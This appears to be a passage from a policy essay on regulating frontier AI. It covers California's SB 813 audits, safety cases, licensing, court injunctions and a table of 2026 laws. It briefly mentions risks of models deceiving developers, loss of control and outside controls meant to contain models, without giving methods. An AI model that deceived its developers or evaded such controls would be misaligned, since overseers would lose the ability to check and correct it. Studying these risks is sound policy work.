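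The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later versions dropped the presumption too. Newsom signed the final act on 9 September 2026. Under its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. The act does not require developers to have an audit, and failing to meet a standard identified under it does not by itself make anyone liable.

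This is close to how Hand treated common practice in the tugboat case, as evidence that a court weighs and may reject. Custom is whatever the trade happens to do, whereas an auditor compares a company with a written standard. A good audit is therefore better evidence than custom when the standard demands more than common practice. If the standard copies what the five leading developers already do, the audit adds little except proof that the company did it.

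SB 813 refers to the fact that a company was audited, but not to the result. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But nothing in the act limits the use of audits to defendants, so a claimant could point to an audit that found a fault the company ignored. The American Law Institute's rule on clinical guidelines is more one-sided, since a guideline can help the doctor but can't establish a breach. SB 813 is fairer to injured people, but it gives a company that expects a bad audit a reason not to commission one.

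The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company met a sound independent standard. If so, the final wording changes little, and the act will mainly create a supply of credible auditors. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for designating auditors. A companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors starting in 2029. An auditor may not assign someone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the client within the previous 12 months.

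Another new Californian law, SB 1119, does require operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). California will therefore require outside checks on companion chatbots but not on frontier models, even those that can attack computer networks.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a company's written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system will be safe enough in a particular use. A regulator can refuse to let work start until it accepts the argument, whereas an auditor mostly checks what a company has already done. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

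The British regulator uses an open standard that requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a mine roadway that collapsed on a miner, the Court of Appeal explained that this means an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than Hand's formula. If a precaution costs $15 million and avoids $10 million of expected harm, Hand's formula would not require it, but the British regulator would, unless it considered a cost of 1.5 times the expected harm grossly disproportionate.

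*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), describes arguments an AI developer could make that a model is safe. The developer could show that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even though it could do great harm. For systems too advanced for people to assess, the developer might have to rely on the judgment of other AI systems it has reason to trust. The first argument is the easiest to check, but it stops working as models become more capable.

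A safety case can also be completed without making anyone safer. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the compilers of the aircraft's safety case had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. A regulator can't tell from the conclusion of such a document whether the system is safe, so an independent reviewer has to check whether the evidence would have looked different if the system were dangerous.

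### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a regulator has to approve a model before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in June 2026, comparing AI with aircraft. Qualified outside testers would examine the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could block or reverse a release. A draft federal bill published the same month does not go that far, but it would license verification organisations and require each large developer to engage one twice a year.

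Aviation also shows how licensing can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. The agency relied on Boeing partly because Boeing knew the aircraft best. A regulator would have the same reason to rely on a frontier AI developer, which would know its own model best.

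A licensing law also has to define who needs a licence, and the definition can go out of date. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year. After two years, a model that once needed just over 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and a law with this threshold would no longer cover it. A regulator could add tests of what a model can do, but it would first have to know that the model exists.

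### Court orders against threatened harm

A court can also act before harm occurs. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order closing a hazardous waste site above an abandoned coal mine and making the owner remove the waste. The underground contamination that the villagers feared had not happened, but the court thought serious harm likely enough to justify the order. The site's government permits did not prevent the court from making its own assessment.

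California is seeking a similar order. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, calling the company's conduct a public nuisance and asking a judge to order changes to its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point appeals to common practice, which would not decide the matter under *The T. J. Hooper*.

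A court order can stop dangerous work faster than damages can deter it, but only if someone outside the company knows about the danger. California did not sue until four months after an attack. The judge would also have to supervise changes to a technology that few outsiders understand. Newsom's panel wants state officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system. That would be faster than a lawsuit, but officials would lack the same information.

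### Where the main laws stand

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who judges | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general | Rules on publishing and reporting; the company writes its own safety standard |
| California SB 813 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary auditor, then a court | No new duty of care; audits are evidence under the open standard of reasonable care |
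| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | State officials | Rules similar to SB 53's, with faster reporting |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in May 2026; now law unless the governor vetoed it | Annual auditor | A rule requiring audits, mostly against the company's own framework |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission | An open standard, with a code of practice to fill in details |
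| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | The company and its chosen auditor | Open commitments without legal force |

By the start of July, Governor Pritzker had signalled he would sign the Illinois bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An Illinois bill also becomes law if the governor does nothing for 60 days, so only a veto could have stopped it.

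Most of the American measures set rules about procedure and leave the required level of safety to the company. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was an open standard much like the one in negligence, but applied before release. The amended act follows California's approach.

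The EU's law comes closest to a binding standard of care. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, and assess and mitigate risks to society as a whole. They can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Because "the state of the art" depends on what the best developers can do, the requirement can become stricter without a new law.

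The White House accord commits the six companies that signed it to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in September 2026 in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NPR notes that the accord isn't binding. The accord might still matter in a negligence case, because a company that promised to have an outside auditor would find it hard to argue that a careful developer doesn't need one.

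### From principles to rules

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues explain how regulators could move from open standards to detailed requirements. They weigh the two much as Kaplow does, and add that detailed rules encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with mandatory principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. They think the requirements should probably become more specific over time.

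The recommendation to rely on broad principles assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. These assumptions hold better for some problems than others. Nobody yet knows how much evidence should satisfy a regulator that a model won't deceive its developer, so a broad principle is the best available option. But several leading companies have connected security tests to real systems by mistake, and a regulator could reasonably require an independent check of the network before every such test. Anaesthetists likewise wrote their monitoring standards after comparing enough accidents to know what to require.

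This approach depends on the regulator, who has to decide whether a developer's explanation is good enough under the principle. An inexperienced official may accept whatever the company says. Without skilled supervisors, a law that starts with principles could turn out much like the voluntary commitments it was meant to replace.

Ramakrishnan proposes penalizing developers that omit a precaution a comparable developer uses, so the most careful developer could also raise the standard for the others. The penalty would come after a catastrophe, but companies would know beforehand which precautions they had to match. Under this rule, the one towing company that supplied radios in the tugboat case would have been enough to set the standard.

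The standard could rise quickly. Suppose five developers share ten precautions and each also takes two that nobody else takes. Custom would require only the ten they share. To be sure of avoiding the penalty, each developer would need all twenty, which means adding eight, some of which might be expensive and useless. Requiring only precautions that pass Hand's test would fix this, but judges would then have to decide more after the event. Developers could also quietly agree not to try anything new, or keep a precaution secret so that competitors had no fair chance to copy it. Published frameworks would make such secrecy harder.

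### Frozen practice and untrusted measures

Developers object that advance review will lock in today's methods. This is a real risk because a reviewer who knows only the usual approach may reject a better one, just as a court that judges by custom may penalise a surgeon who innovates. The California Chamber of Commerce also argued that the seven-member commission in an earlier version of SB 813 could not have enough expertise for so many industries. The final act dropped the commission and relies on working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

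A safety case reduces the risk that a standard will lock in current practice, because the developer may use any method it can justify. Regulators can also put expiry dates on specific rules, so that someone has to defend them again. This risk is greatest when reviewers come from established companies and a newcomer has a cheaper way to achieve the same safety. The newcomer would need a right of appeal to people who don't compete with it.

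The other common objection is that nobody trusts the measures. Industry groups opposing AB 1405 in 2025 called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", without agreed procedures or enough resources. This is a strong argument against letting a certificate settle a lawsuit, but a weaker one against review in general, because many useful questions can be answered without measuring overall safety. A reviewer can establish whether a test computer was isolated, whether the company investigated a warning, and whether it did what it promised in its framework.

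Even unreliable tests can be worth using if the possible harm is large. Suppose a regulator reviews 50 models, two of which would each cause $20 billion of harm. Its tests catch one of the two and wrongly delay five safe models, and each delay costs the public $500 million. The review prevents $20 billion of harm and costs $2.5 billion. But if approval made developers careless enough to cause another $20 billion disaster, the review would leave society $2.5 billion worse off. Treating approval as permission to proceed, while keeping developers liable for what they do next, is therefore safer.
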